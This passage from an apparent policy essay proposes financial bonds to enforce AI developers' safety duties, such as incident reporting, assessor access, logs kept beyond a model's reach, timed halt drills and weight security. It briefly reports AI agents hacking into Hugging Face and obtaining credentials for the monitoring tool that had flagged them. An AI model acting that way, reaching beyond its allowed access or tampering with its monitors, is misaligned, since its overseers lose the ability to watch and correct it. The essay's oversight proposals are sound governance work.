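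Whether a developer forfeits its bond also depends on how an incident is defined. California said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Constantin noted that Europe's reporting rules might not cover a model used only inside the company. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A bond should cover any unauthorized access by a developer's model to someone else's computers, even if the model is unreleased and nobody is hurt.

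OpenAI's public announcement would have met a 72-hour limit only if the company had first learned of its models' role on or after 18 July. OpenAI could also have met the limit by reporting privately to the agency before the announcement, and the bond should require only that private report. Victims and other developers need a quick warning, while a full explanation can take weeks.

### Which duties suit a bond

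A bond works best for a duty that people can choose to perform, that an outsider can check, and that is still worth performing late. Giving an assessor access meets all three conditions. If a developer opens its records two days late, it can forfeit two days' worth of the bond, and the assessor can still do the work.

Record-keeping is also suitable, but D has to keep the records where its models can't change them. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The bond could require D to copy its logs every hour to a store controlled by the assessor. Any gap of more than two hours would count as a default, though D could still plead an outage outside its control.

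Halting a run on order is also a suitable condition, although lateness does more harm here. The sample condition gives D six hours, and much of the damage at Hugging Face was done in only 13 hours. Twice a year, the agency could test D by ordering it, without warning, to stop one training job while the assessor timed the response. If D failed, it could forfeit one ordinary daily tranche of $23.4 million, and the agency would learn that D couldn't stop quickly before it needed D to do so.

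Securing weights and containing a model call mainly for prevention, because D may do its best and still fail, and paying afterward doesn't undo the damage. Before D tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, the assessor should try to break out of the test environment, and the agency should be able to forbid the test if the assessor succeeds. D should also limit how many employees can copy the weights, and require two of them to approve each transfer. A bond could secure D's promise to undergo an inspection on a set date or to repair a fault, but it can't replace the inspector's power to refuse permission.

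Making D forfeit a large sum whenever someone steals its weights might even do harm. D already has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights from rivals, so the bond might add little incentive. D could also conceal a theft to avoid the forfeiture, just when the government and other companies needed to prepare for an attacker with a powerful new model. D should therefore keep the reporting bond if it reports the theft within 72 hours and lose the whole sum if it stays silent.
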